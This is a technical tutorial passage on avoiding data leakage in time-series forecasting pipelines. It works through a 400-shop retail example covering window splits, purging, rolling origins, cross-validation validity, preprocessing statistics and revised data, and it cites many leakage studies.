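# Avoiding data leakage in time-series forecasting with clustering, model selection and refitting

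## What the pipeline does and what its test score is meant to measure

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of later values from earlier ones, such as next month's electricity demand in a city or the number of patients arriving at a hospital. An organisation with hundreds of such series usually forecasts them with a pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs that repairs the data, groups similar series, fits models and picks among them. To measure how well the pipeline works, an analyst holds back the most recent stretch of data, has the finished pipeline forecast it, and calculates the error. That error is a reliable measure only if the pipeline used nothing from the held-back stretch earlier. Otherwise the test suffers from data leakage, which means that the forecaster was built or chosen using information that would not have been available when the forecast was made.

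Leakage is common in published work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers on errors in machine-learning practice from 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, affecting 294 studies in total. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction, where papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

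### The running example

A retail chain has the weekly sales of 400 shops over 156 weeks, which is three years. At the end of a week it wants a forecast of each shop's sales for the next four. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call the last known data point the forecast origin and the distance ahead the horizon, so a forecast with its origin at week 130 and a horizon of four weeks covers weeks 131 to 134. The analyst cuts the 156 weeks into three consecutive periods:

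| Period | Weeks | Sales figures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–104 | 41,600 | fitting models |
| Validation | 105–130 | 10,400 | making choices |
| Test | 131–156 | 10,400 | measuring the error of the finished system |

If week 1 falls in early January, the validation period runs from January to June and the test period from July to December, Christmas included. (Rolling-origin evaluation, which repeats the test with later origins and lets earlier test data join the training data, is a variation on the same cut.)

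The pipeline first preprocesses the data by filling in the weeks missing for some shops and putting all the series on a common scale, typically by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. It rescales the series because a city-centre shop may sell fifty times as much as a village one. It then cuts each series into windows, each of which is one training or test example with a run of past values as input and the following value or values as target. With twelve weeks of input and four of target, the 104 training weeks give 89 windows per shop, or 35,600 across the 400 shops.

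Pooling shops gives a model more windows to learn from. A local model forecasts one shop, using parameters estimated from that shop's 89 windows alone. A pooled model, which the literature calls a global model, is a single forecasting function fitted to all 35,600 windows. It still forecasts each shop from that shop's own recent sales, but it uses the same parameters for every shop. A cluster model is fitted only to the shops in one group, so a cluster of 60 shops would supply 5,340 windows. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2021) describes all of these as partitions of the same set of series, which here means 400 groups of one shop, one group of 400, or something in between.

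They also prove that a pooled model can in principle reproduce any forecasts that a collection of local models makes, however different the series are, though it may need a longer run of past values. Splitting the shops is therefore never strictly necessary, but it may help in practice. In *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023) argue that if the series fall into groups whose histories are useless for forecasting each other, a separate model for each group should forecast better. Neither argument shows whether to split these 400 shops, so the pipeline needs a validation period.

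The pipeline sorts the shops into at most seven clusters. It may group them by the shape of their sales curves or, as López-Oriona and colleagues do, by forecast accuracy. Their algorithm starts with a random division, fits one model per cluster to the training data, and moves each series to the cluster whose model forecasts its validation data best. It repeats the fitting and moving until the models stop changing.

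The analyst then chooses the number of clusters, from one to seven (one cluster is the pooled model), and the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before fitting, such as the number of past weeks in a window. The pipeline also has a fallback rule, which switches a cluster's shops back to the pooled model when the cluster model does no better on validation data. Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, use such a rule in a pipeline for road-traffic data, comparing the two models' average validation error over the members of each cluster.

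At this point the analyst freezes the choices. The pipeline then refits the chosen models, estimating their parameters on weeks 1 to 130 to include the newest half-year of data, and forecasts the test period.

### What the test score estimates

Suppose the refitted system issues a forecast every week from week 130 to week 152. That makes 23 origins, and with 400 shops and four weeks per forecast the test yields 36,800 individual errors. The test score is their average size:

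$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{36{,}800}\sum_{i=1}^{400}\;\sum_{t=130}^{152}\;\sum_{h=1}^{4}\left|\,y_{i,t+h}-\hat{y}_{i,t+h}\right|$$

Here $y_{i,t+h}$ is what shop $i$ sold in week $t+h$, and $\hat{y}_{i,t+h}$ is the forecast made at origin $t$. As the origin moves forward, the system takes the newest sales as inputs, which is legitimate because the chain would have them by then. The parameters and the choices stay as they were at the end of week 130.

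The test score estimates the error the chain should expect when it runs the whole procedure on the data it has and applies the result to a future period. This is $E[L(A(D),F)]$, where $D$ is the data on file, $A$ is the whole procedure, $F$ is the future period and $L$ is the average error. $A$ includes gap filling, scaling and the search over one to seven clusters. Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that model selection is an integral part of fitting, and that an analyst must repeat it for every new sample of data. So if the pipeline chose five clusters, its test score applies to the procedure of trying one to seven and keeping the best on validation data, which might well choose three next year.

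Even without leakage, the score is a rough estimate, because all 36,800 errors come from one half-year, and a warm autumn or a price war would push thousands of them in the same direction. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that errors from a single period can reflect patterns peculiar to it, such as Christmas sales. This imprecision can make the system look better or worse than it is, whereas leakage mostly makes it look better, and adding more shops does not average out the effect of leakage.

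### A definition and a working rule

The standard definition of leakage, from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012), is the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on what the forecast is for. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, ties it to the prediction time, the target population and the intended use. The chain wants a forecast for these 400 shops at the end of the week, using the data on file at that moment.

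As a working rule, every number, label and decision behind a forecast must be computable at the forecast origin. The numbers include scaling means and model coefficients. A label might be "shop 212 belongs to cluster 4", and a decision might be to use five clusters or to switch cluster 4 back to the pooled model.

A forecast can use only information that exists when it is issued, whatever date that information refers to. It can use the date of next year's Easter or a promotion that head office has already scheduled. Hewamalage and colleagues likewise admit future values of outside variables as inputs if the forecaster knows them in advance. But some figures about the past arrive too late to use. If week 130's till totals are available only on the following Wednesday, a forecast issued on Monday cannot include them. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that takes whole-day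 summaries as input. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is in effect a same-day model.

Some definitions of leakage are broader. Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when the test data do not come from the population that the claim is about. This would happen if the chain tested only on city shops but reported the result for all its shops. The working rule does not cover this, because every number in such a test may have been computable in time. The fault is serious, but the chain would fix it by choosing different test shops, not by taking more care with dates.

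### How test data reaches the result

There are two routes. Test values can shape the forecasts, or test errors can pick among options.

Test values can shape forecasts through the way the windows are split. Suppose the analyst cuts all 156 weeks into windows and then divides the windows into training and test sets. A window with its origin at week 129 has weeks 130 to 133 as its target. If this window goes into the training set, the fitting procedure adjusts the model's coefficients to test sales from weeks 131 to 133. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes this as a common form of leakage in the field. A scaling mean taken over all 156 weeks is a less obvious leak, but it also brings the sales level of the last 26 weeks into every training window.

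The harm from leakage depends on what information leaks. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 comparisons on classification tasks, each between a clean and a leaky pipeline on the same data split. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, which reflects how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Leaks that used the test cases' labels, or copied test cases into the training data, raised ROC-AUC by 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on average. Scaling and gap filling with statistics from the full data, which leaked only the test cases' inputs, changed it by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

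That last result may not hold for the shops, because Sharma's study used random splits and excluded temporal leakage. More importantly, a table of independent cases keeps inputs and targets in separate columns, while a sales series has only one column, so the same value can be both. Week 135, for example, is a target at origin 131 and an input at origin 135. A mean over all the weeks therefore includes values the model is supposed to predict.

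Using test errors can bias the reported result even if no test value enters a model. Suppose the analyst builds seven systems, with one to seven clusters, each strictly from weeks 1 to 130, computes the test error of all seven, and reports the lowest. Each error is a fair estimate for its own system, but the lowest tends to be too low, because a system can come out lowest partly by luck in these particular 26 weeks. If $e_k$ is the test error with $k$ clusters, then $E[\min_k e_k] \le \min_k E[e_k]$, so on average the reported figure is no higher than the true error of even the best of the seven, and usually it is lower. This gap is selection bias, and its size depends on how many options the analyst tried and how noisy their errors are. The procedure breaks the working rule, because nobody at the end of week 130 could have used errors from weeks 131 to 156 to choose, say, five clusters.

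In *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) define training data broadly, as any data that researchers use to make decisions as well as the data to which an algorithm fits its parameters. They don't cover time series, but their argument doesn't depend on the order of the data. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls the same fault multi-test leakage. It is hard to spot in a finished program because the code for each run is clean, and the leak happened when the analyst looked at seven scores and kept one.

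### Leakage into the validation score alone

In validation, models fitted on weeks 1 to 104 forecast weeks 105 to 130, and the analyst compares their errors. For validation to match the conditions of the test, the working rule has to hold there too, with the first origin moved back to week 104. A pipeline can break the rule at week 104 and still follow it at week 130. For example, it might scale the series with statistics from weeks 1 to 130 before it compares the options. The validation errors will then probably be too low. But the chain has all those figures at the end of week 130, so no test data has leaked in, and the test score is still a valid estimate for the procedure, including its flawed scaling.

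A leak into the validation period can distort the pipeline's choices, because leaks rarely lower the error of every option equally. If they did, the ranking would stay the same and no harm would follow. In Sharma's experiments, copying test cases into the training data raised the score of random forests, a flexible method, by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by only 0.65. A similar leak into the validation period would favour the flexible model. The analyst would keep it, and the test would then correctly measure a worse system than the pipeline could have produced.

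A misleading validation score can lead to a poor choice even when no future values are involved. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on each to lower its cross-validation error, a validation error averaged over several splits. That error kept falling, but the true error, which they could calculate because they had designed the data, fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the tuning began to fit random variation in the sample.

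The traffic pipeline of Ma and colleagues has a mild version of this problem, although its test is clean. They compute all preprocessing statistics on training data, freeze the fallback decisions before the refit, and use the test period once. But they assign each series to the cluster whose model forecast its validation data best, then use the same data to choose between the cluster model and the pooled one. This favours the cluster model, so the pipeline will probably fall back to the pooled model less often than it should. Ma and colleagues present the fallback as a safeguard against doing worse than the pooled model, which it is on the validation data, but it gives weaker protection on new data.

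## Dividing the data in time

The running example divides the weeks into three periods, one each for fitting models, choosing among them and measuring their accuracy. The analyst still has to decide how many forecasts to make in the test period and how to handle windows that begin in one period and end in another.

### Fixed and rolling origins

In fixed-origin evaluation, the analyst makes one forecast per series, from the last week before the test period. For the chain, this is a forecast at the end of week 130 for weeks 131 to 134, which yields 1,600 errors, all from July. Covering the whole half-year from that origin would require a 26-week horizon, which is a different task because the best model at 26 weeks may not be the best at four. Last week's sales, for example, are a better guide to next week's sales than to sales at Christmas. Forecasting competitions still use fixed origins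 because the organisers can then withhold the test values.

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecast from later origins, and the chain's test uses 23 of them. Hewamalage and colleagues consider this the more practical setup for most real applications because it gives many errors at each horizon and spreads them over different phases of the business year. The analyst may also skip some origins and forecast only from weeks 130, 134, 138 and so on.

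The chain's system keeps its parameters fixed as the forecast origin moves. If a system re-estimates them at each origin, the analyst must decide how far back the training data should go. An expanding window always starts at week 1, so the system trains on weeks 1–130, then 1–131, then 1–132. A sliding window stays the same length by dropping the oldest week each time, so the system trains on weeks 1–130, then 2–131, then 3–132.

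Short series have too little data to discard any, so an expanding span suits them. A sliding span can help when old patterns no longer hold, particularly with autoregressive models. These models predict a value from a fixed number of preceding values and give a window from three years ago the same weight as one from last month. The choice hardly matters with exponential smoothing, which already gives old data little weight.

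Rolling origins also make leakage harder to spot. Week 131 should be a test value at origin 130 and a training value at origin 131, so the program has to move it from the test set to the training set between those two origins. If the program moves it one step early, the score improves and no error message appears. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely check this and mostly have to trust whoever wrote the software.

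### Random folds

Outside forecasting, analysts usually estimate a model's error by k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the examples and split them into, say, five equal folds. They then fit the model on four folds, measure its error on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. The method is popular because it uses every example for both fitting and testing.

When windows overlap, however, the shuffle puts some of the held-out target values into the training data. For example, one shop's window with its origin at week 60 has weeks 61 to 64 as its target. Six neighbouring windows, with origins at weeks 57–59 and 61–63, share at least one of those target weeks. On average, about five of the six are in the training folds, and the chance that none is there is roughly 1 in 16,000. The 15 windows with origins at weeks 61 to 75 also have at least one of the four target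 weeks among their inputs.

Even without any overlap, the model trains on future data. If a competitor opening next door caused a slump in week 58, a model whose training data includes weeks 65 to 104 has learnt how long the slump lasted, which nobody knew in week 60.

How much this matters depends on the data. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared random folds with time-ordered splits on classification tasks, using AUC, the ranking measure in Sharma's experiments. Random folds raised AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, but the difference was close to zero on 92 currency datasets included as a control. Roth attributes the contrast to drift (change in the data over time), which the currency data lack. These datasets are tables with one row per case, so the 0.023 mostly reflects training on later cases. In forecasting data, overlapping windows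 could add to the difference.

### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Random folds do have a serious defence. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that ordinary k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, provided that the models' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose that each week's sales depend on the $p$ weeks before, plus a random shock:

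$$y_t = f(y_{t-1},\dots,y_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose we hold out the example whose target is week 60. Other examples in the training data still contain week 60's sales as an input. But the only part of $y_{60}$ that a good model cannot work out from the preceding weeks is the shock $\varepsilon_{60}$, and if the shocks are unrelated, the other examples' targets don't help predict it. Predicting a held-out value in the middle of the series is then as hard as predicting the next value, so the order of the data no longer matters.

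A model with too few lags leaves a pattern in its errors, so that one forecast that is too low tends to follow another. Training examples close in time to a held-out example then carry information about it, and cross-validation underestimates the true error. The Ljung–Box test detects such patterns, and the R function *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, combines it with k-fold cross-validation for autoregressions. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend k-fold for short series, where an early forecast origin would leave almost nothing to train on, and time-ordered evaluation for longer series.

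The chain cannot rely on this defence, because its targets are four weeks long. Take the simplest autoregression, $y_{t+1} = \phi y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, and forecast two weeks ahead. Even with the correct model, the errors from two neighbouring origins are

$$\text{origin } t:\ \varepsilon_{t+2} + \phi\,\varepsilon_{t+1} \qquad\qquad \text{origin } t+1:\ \varepsilon_{t+3} + \phi\,\varepsilon_{t+2}$$

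Both contain $\varepsilon_{t+2}$, so they are correlated however good the model is. With a four-week horizon, windows up to three weeks apart share shocks.

Pooling data across shops can also cause leakage, because shocks can be correlated across shops. Suppose a heatwave lifts sales everywhere in week 60. A flexible pooled model with the week number as an input can learn from 300 shops that sales were high that week and use this to predict week 60 for the other 100, although a real forecast would be made before any shop's week 60 sales were known.

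The result also assumes stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Hewamalage and colleagues report that *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* (2020) found that blocked cross-validation, where each fold is an unbroken stretch of time, worked best on stationary series, while evaluation in time order was the right choice on non-stationary ones. They object that the models in that comparison could not handle non-stationarity, so the forecasts may have been too poor for the choice of validation method to matter much. They think k-fold can be valid again for pure autoregressions if the analyst first makes the series stationary, for example by forecasting week-to-week changes. It remains unsuitable for exponential smoothing and recurrent networks, which step through a series in order and cannot skip the held-out parts.

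Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, goes further and argues that cross-validation is generally biased in small samples even when the errors are uncorrelated. The argument uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time. Write $\mu_i$ for the best possible prediction of example $i$, $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ for the prediction of a model fitted without it, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the shocks. The expected cross-validation error over $T$ examples is

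$$\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_i E(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_{-i})^2 - \frac{2}{T}\sum_i E(\tilde\mu_{-i}\,\varepsilon_i)$$

The analyst wants to compare the middle term between models. The last term should be zero, as it is for independent data. In a time series, $\varepsilon_{60}$ is part of $y_{60}$, and $y_{60}$ is an input to the example for week 61, which stays in the training data. The fitted coefficients therefore depend on $\varepsilon_{60}$, and so does the prediction for week 60. Lusompa notes one exception, the last example in the series, because no later example uses its value as an input. Predicting it from all the earlier examples is forecasting in time order.

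Lusompa's bias can differ between models, so it can change which model is selected, but it vanishes as the series gets longer. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't estimate its size. This leaves open how much the bias matters in practice for short series, where k-fold could help most.

### Which windows to keep

A window with origin $t$, $p$ weeks of input and horizon $h$ has weeks $t-p+1$ to $t$ as its inputs and weeks $t+1$ to $t+h$ as its target. An analyst who fits a model at the end of week $T$ needs the whole target, and has it only if its last week is over. A window may therefore enter the training data only if

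$$t + h \le T$$

For the chain, $p = 12$ and $h = 4$. With $T = 104$, the last training window has its origin at week 100. Cutting all 156 weeks into windows gives 141 per shop, which divide as follows:

| Origins | Weeks in the targets | Use | Windows per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–100 | 13–104 | training | 89 |
| 101–103 | 102–107 | drop | 3 |
| 104–126 | 105–130 | validation | 23 |
| 127–129 | 128–133 | drop | 3 |
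| 130–152 | 131–156 | test | 23 |

Putting the window with its origin at week 102 in the training set would leak weeks 105 and 106 to the model. The window does not belong in the validation set either, because its future includes weeks 103 and 104, which the model has already trained on. The analyst therefore drops it. Dropping all such windows removes 2,400 of the 56,400 windows across the 400 shops.

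A forecast's inputs may come from an earlier period than its targets. The first test forecast, made from week 130, uses weeks 119 to 130 as inputs. These all fall in the validation period, but the chain would already have those figures when making the forecast. Taking inputs only from test weeks would delay the first test forecast to week 142, reduce the number of origins from 23 to 11, and leave the first twelve weeks of the test period without forecasts.

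After freezing the choices, the analyst refits on weeks 1 to 130, so $T$ becomes 130. The windows with origins at weeks 101 to 103 can now be used for training, and each shop supplies 115 training windows instead of 89. The windows with origins at weeks 127 to 129 remain excluded. If the system refits at every origin, $T$ moves forward with the origin.

A common mistake is to filter windows by origin instead of by the end of the target. A program that keeps every window with $t \le 104$ includes four windows per shop whose targets extend into the validation period, one for each week of the horizon. If sales figures reach head office $d$ weeks late, the condition tightens to $t + h + d \le T$.

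### Purging and gaps

Dropping the windows that straddle a boundary is an example of purging, which means removing from the training data every example that overlaps in time with the test targets. In a chronological split, purging removes three windows per shop at each boundary. Blocked cross-validation removes more, because the training data lie on both sides of the test block. Suppose the chain tests on weeks 61 to 70. Earlier training windows must have their origin at week 56 or before, so that their targets end by week 60. Later ones must have their origin at week 82 or after, so that their twelve input weeks begin after week 70. The analyst therefore purges 18 windows per shop to test on seven.

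Some analysts also leave a gap of unused data next to the test block, because nearby observations may still resemble it too closely. Financial analysts call a gap after the test block an embargo. *Beyond average warming* (2026), a study of daily temperature curves, leaves a gap on both sides. It excludes an observation $i$ from the training data if $|i - j| \le g$ for any observation $j$ in the test block, where $g$ is the length of the gap. It also repeats the whole procedure with shifted block boundaries, so that the result depends less on where they fall. Lusompa also suggests block methods to anyone worried about the small-sample bias.

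A chronological split can also leave a gap between the training and test data. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) forecasts surges in alerts from a network intrusion detector. It trains on the first 70% of its data and tests on the rest, excluding the 30 minutes on either side of the split.

Leaving a gap between the training and test periods is harmless when observations are plentiful, but it is not needed to prevent leakage if every training window already satisfies the boundary rule. Sales in week 131 resemble those in week 130, and a forecaster at the end of week 130 is entitled to use that similarity. A month's gap would make the training data a month older in the test than in use, so the score would probably be slightly too pessimistic. The exception is data that arrive late, for which the gap should match the delay.

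### An experiment on windows cut too early

In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed measured the effect of cutting the full series into windows before dividing the data. They compared this leaky method with a clean one, in which they divided the series first and then cut windows inside each part. They used 1,462 daily mean temperatures from January 2013 to April 2017 and one LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

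They compared the arms under an 80/20 split into training and test data, a 70/10/20 split with a validation period in between, and ten unshuffled folds. They repeated each run ten times from different random starting points. The table shows by how many per cent the root mean squared error was lower in the leaky arm:

| Days of input | Lag step | 80/20 | 70/10/20 | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
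| 7 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2 | −2.5 | 1.6 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 20.5 |

The lag step is how far ahead the network forecasts. Leakage seems to do little harm under the chronological splits, where the gain is at most 5%, but a lot under 10-fold cross-validation, where it reaches 20.5%. Albelali and Ahmed recommend dividing the data before cutting it into windows.

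But the two arms also differ in which days they forecast. In the clean arm, the inputs for each test part come only from that part, so with ten days of input the network never forecasts the part's first ten days. Over ten folds, this leaves out about 100 of the 1,462 days, which the leaky arm includes. If those days were unusually easy or hard to forecast, the gain would change even without a leak.

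The clean arm of the 10-fold comparison also breaks the working rule. In both arms, the network trains on days that come after the test days in every fold except the last. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of the windows at the edges of the folds, not the harm of training on future data.

With ten days of input and a lag step of 1, only about ten of the roughly 1,300 training windows per fold have test days among their inputs. The number is much the same at the longer lag steps, so it is hard to see how these windows could cut the error there by a fifth. In the leaky 10-fold arm, the network also did better two days ahead (an error of 1.68 degrees) than one day ahead (1.86), which is odd because temperature is usually harder to predict further ahead. The 19.3% is uncertain too, because the clean error at lag step 2 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47.

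Under the chronological splits, one-day-ahead forecasts have no leakage. No target is longer than a day, so no window straddles the boundary, and even windows cut before the split satisfy the boundary rule. The gains of 2 to 5% in those cells must come from the different test days or from chance.

The ten repetitions vary the network's starting point but use the same temperature series, so we can infer little about other series or models from the narrow confidence intervals. Albelali and Ahmed also chose the training configuration for this comparison because its error was high in the leaky runs, which they interpreted as sensitivity to leakage before they had a clean run to check against. A difference between chronological splits and folds is still plausible, because one boundary exposes far fewer windows to leakage than ten folds do, but the 20.5% is not a usable estimate of the effect of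 leakage.

### Series that end on different dates

The chain's 400 series all end in week 156, so one cut at week 130 separates past from future for every shop. Series collected from many sources often end on different dates. Suppose one shop's file ends in June and another's in December, and the analyst holds back the last 26 weeks of each. The second shop's training data then run to June and cover the first shop's whole test period, so a pooled model can learn from them about a heatwave or a lockdown in that period. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also lists overlap in time among correlated series as a source of over-optimistic results. Cutting all series at the same calendar date, rather than by position in the file, prevents this leakage.

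In the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, the series were not aligned in time, and entrants to M4 did not know the dates. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, describe how their team exploited this. For each of the 4,227 daily series, their program took the last 14 known days and searched the whole collection for a 14-day stretch that correlated with them at 0.9999 or higher. When it found one, it copied the 14 days that followed that stretch, rescaled them, and used them as the forecast.

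The program found a usable match for 518 series. On those, its error was about 9% of the naive forecast's, which repeats the last value. Across all the daily series, the copying lowered the team's relative error from 0.995 to 0.903, where the naive forecast scores 1. These figures are for a corrected program; the team's actual entry had two bugs and scored 0.930. Keeping the test values secret did not protect the competition, because some of them were also in other series' training data.

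After the organisers published the dates, Ingel and colleagues found that only 26% of the copied stretches came from the future. When they allowed copying only from the past, the relative error was still 0.917, so most of the gain remained. They also found 1,004 series with long stretches that almost perfectly matched another series or another part of the same one. They suspect that M4's sources contain duplicated, rearranged and misdated data.

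If the dates are right, copying an older stretch does not break the working rule, since the values were already available at the forecast origin. The score is still misleading, because a method that works by finding accidental copies will be useless on data without them.

The R package *tsdataleaks* (Talagala, 2024) looks for such copies. The user supplies the training series, a segment length and a correlation cut-off. The package takes the last segment of each series, slides it along every series one step at a time, and calculates the correlation at each position. It reports every position where the absolute correlation reaches the cut-off. Because correlation does not depend on level or scale, the search also finds copies that have been multiplied by a constant or shifted up or down.

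A match reveals the future only if more data follow it. For example, if the end of series A matches the beginning of series B, the next values of B are probably A's future. In the yearly series of the first M competition, with six-year segments and a cut-off of exactly 1, the package found seven matches, three of which were followed by more data.

A cut-off of 1 misses copies with a little noise added, while a lower cut-off combined with a short segment flags segments that match by chance. With twelve-week segments and 130 weeks of data, the chain's 400 shops would give about 19 million comparisons, enough for some pairs that aren't copies to look nearly identical. An analyst should plot the matches before deleting anything.

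A cut by date leaves every shop on both sides of it. That is right for a chain that forecasts its existing shops, but it does not show how a pooled model would do on a shop that has not opened yet. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, divide by series as well as by time: they train on the past of some series and test on the future of others. They tried this on 11 datasets with ten kinds of neural network, hiding 30% of the series until the final test. Choosing models this way led to better final forecasts, while the ordinary split by time gave slightly closer estimates of the error. Dividing by series alone, without a cut in time, would bring back the problem of the heatwave. (In datasets that treat each day of one long record as a separate series, a random division by series is also a random division in time.)

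### Figures revised after the fact

Even when the data are split correctly by date, information can leak if the figures were later revised. Suppose customers return goods in week 132 that they bought in week 130, and the chain corrects its sales figure for week 130. A file downloaded after week 156 contains the corrected figure, so a test forecast with its origin at week 130 that uses this figure as an input includes information from week 132. To prevent this, the analyst has to rebuild the data as they stood at each forecast origin.

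*The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) measures how often a natural way of reconstructing what British electricity traders knew includes forecasts they had not seen. Traders bid in auctions that close at fixed times, and they rely on forecasts of wind power, solar power and demand that a vendor derives from weather models. The archive labels each forecast run with its weather model's start time, but the vendor publishes the run about three to seven hours later and keeps changing it for a while afterwards. A researcher who selects the latest run labelled with a time before the auction closed may therefore get one that no trader had seen when bidding.

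Alfalah compared the timestamps of 128,656 runs from ten weather-model configurations with the closing times of two daily auctions between 2022 and 2026. For six of the ten configurations, the obvious query returned a run that had not yet been published when the auction closed on more than 99% of days at one of the two auctions. For the American GFS model at the day-ahead auction, this happened on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days, so a researcher who checked only winter days would have found almost no errors. The seasons differ because the auctions follow British clock time and the weather models do not, which makes the auction close an hour earlier relative to the runs in summer.

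For 882 of the days, Alfalah then compared the accuracy of the runs the query picked with that of the newest runs already final when the auction closed. The apparent gain from the leak ranged from −9% to +24%, depending on the variable, model, auction and season, and Alfalah concludes that its sign is not predictable. However, of the 15 comparisons that cover all seasons together, 13 showed a gain, one showed no difference and one showed a loss.

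The loss comes from a daily cycle peculiar to this vendor's demand forecasts, in which the 6 a.m. run is the most accurate and later runs are worse. Alfalah measured only the accuracy of these inputs and did not test their effect on a price model. A model built on them could well do worse in live trading than in the test, because it would receive older runs than the ones it had trained on.

The uncertain sign applies to forecast runs that were not yet published or final. Revised measurements are a separate matter. Alfalah downloaded the same records of actual generation and demand in June and again in October 2026. Wind generation had changed on each of the 32 days before the first download, by a median of 0.9% among the values that changed, and demand by 0.2 to 0.3%. None of the auction prices had changed. These figures are a lower bound because they exclude revisions made before the first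 download. The vendor overwrites old values, so nobody can calculate afterwards how much more accurate the revisions would have made a forecast appear.

Alfalah advises storing every version of every figure with its time of arrival. If the old versions are gone, the analyst can either use only figures old enough to have settled, which in this market means more than a month old, or report that the inputs include later revisions. The chain could save a copy of its sales file every Sunday night. Each test forecast would then use the copy saved at the forecast origin, and the analyst could still measure the errors against the final, corrected sales.

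## Computing preprocessing statistics

Splitting the series correctly by date does not prevent leakage if the pipeline has already repaired and rescaled it with statistics from all 156 weeks. Most preprocessing steps estimate something from the data, such as a mean, and then use the estimate to change individual values. The program may estimate only from weeks that are over at the forecast origin, but it may apply the estimate to any later week. Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, call this an addon procedure, in which the program prepares a test observation exactly as it would a training observation, using only estimates from the training data.

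While the chain is still comparing options, its training data are weeks 1 to 104:

| Step | What the program estimates | Weeks it may use | What it does in later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap filling | a fill value, such as the shop's median | 1–104 | inserts the same value, or repeats the last known sales |
| Standardisation | a mean and a standard deviation | 1–104 | subtracts and divides by the same two numbers |
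| Outlier limits | a lower and an upper limit | 1–104 | clips inputs at the same limits |
| Smoothing | an average of neighbouring weeks | up to the forecast origin | averages the current and earlier weeks only |
| Decomposition | a seasonal pattern, a trend or frequency components | 1–104 for the pattern, up to the origin for the rest | extends the pattern forward and decomposes again at each origin |
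| Feature extraction | summary numbers, such as the strength of the trend | 1–104, or the inputs of one window | keeps the numbers, or recalculates them from each window's inputs |

When the chain refits the chosen models, it recalculates these statistics on weeks 1 to 130. Some steps, such as taking logarithms or adding a column for the month, estimate nothing from the data, so the program can apply them to the whole file before the split.

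### Means and standard deviations

To standardise shop $i$, the program calculates

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{104}\sum_{t=1}^{104} y_{i,t} \qquad\qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{104}\sum_{t=1}^{104}(y_{i,t}-\mu_i)^2}$$

and replaces every value, in whatever period, with $z_{i,t} = (y_{i,t}-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$. A forecast $\hat z$ converts back to sales as $\mu_i + \sigma_i \hat z$. The scaled test values will usually not have a mean of 0 or a standard deviation of 1, and the program should leave them that way. The same goes for min–max scaling, which maps the lowest training value to 0 and the highest to 1. A record week in the test period then gets a value above 1. If every test value falls neatly between 0 and 1, the program may have used the test period's own extremes.

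If a series equals 100 for 80 training steps and 130 for 20 test steps, the training mean is 100, but the full-sample mean, which leaks test data, is $(80 \times 100 + 20 \times 130)/100 = 106$. A forecaster that always predicts the mean is off by 30 at each test step with the training mean and by 24 with the full-sample mean, so leakage alone cuts the error by 20%.

*Comment on "mbtransfer"* (2025) criticises a paper on forecasting microbiomes, the communities of microbes in a body, for using test data in preprocessing. The paper rescaled each sample by comparing its counts with each microbe's geometric mean over all samples, including those later used to test the forecasts.

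Many neural forecasters scale each window by the mean and standard deviation of its own inputs instead of using statistics from a fixed training period. These values are always known at the forecast origin. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) treats statistics calculated once over everything before the forecast point as the accurate and leak-free reference. In the example, a forecaster that returns the mean of the last twelve values would still forecast 100 at the first test step but would reach 130 after twelve steps, without any leak.

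### When a leaked scale is harmless

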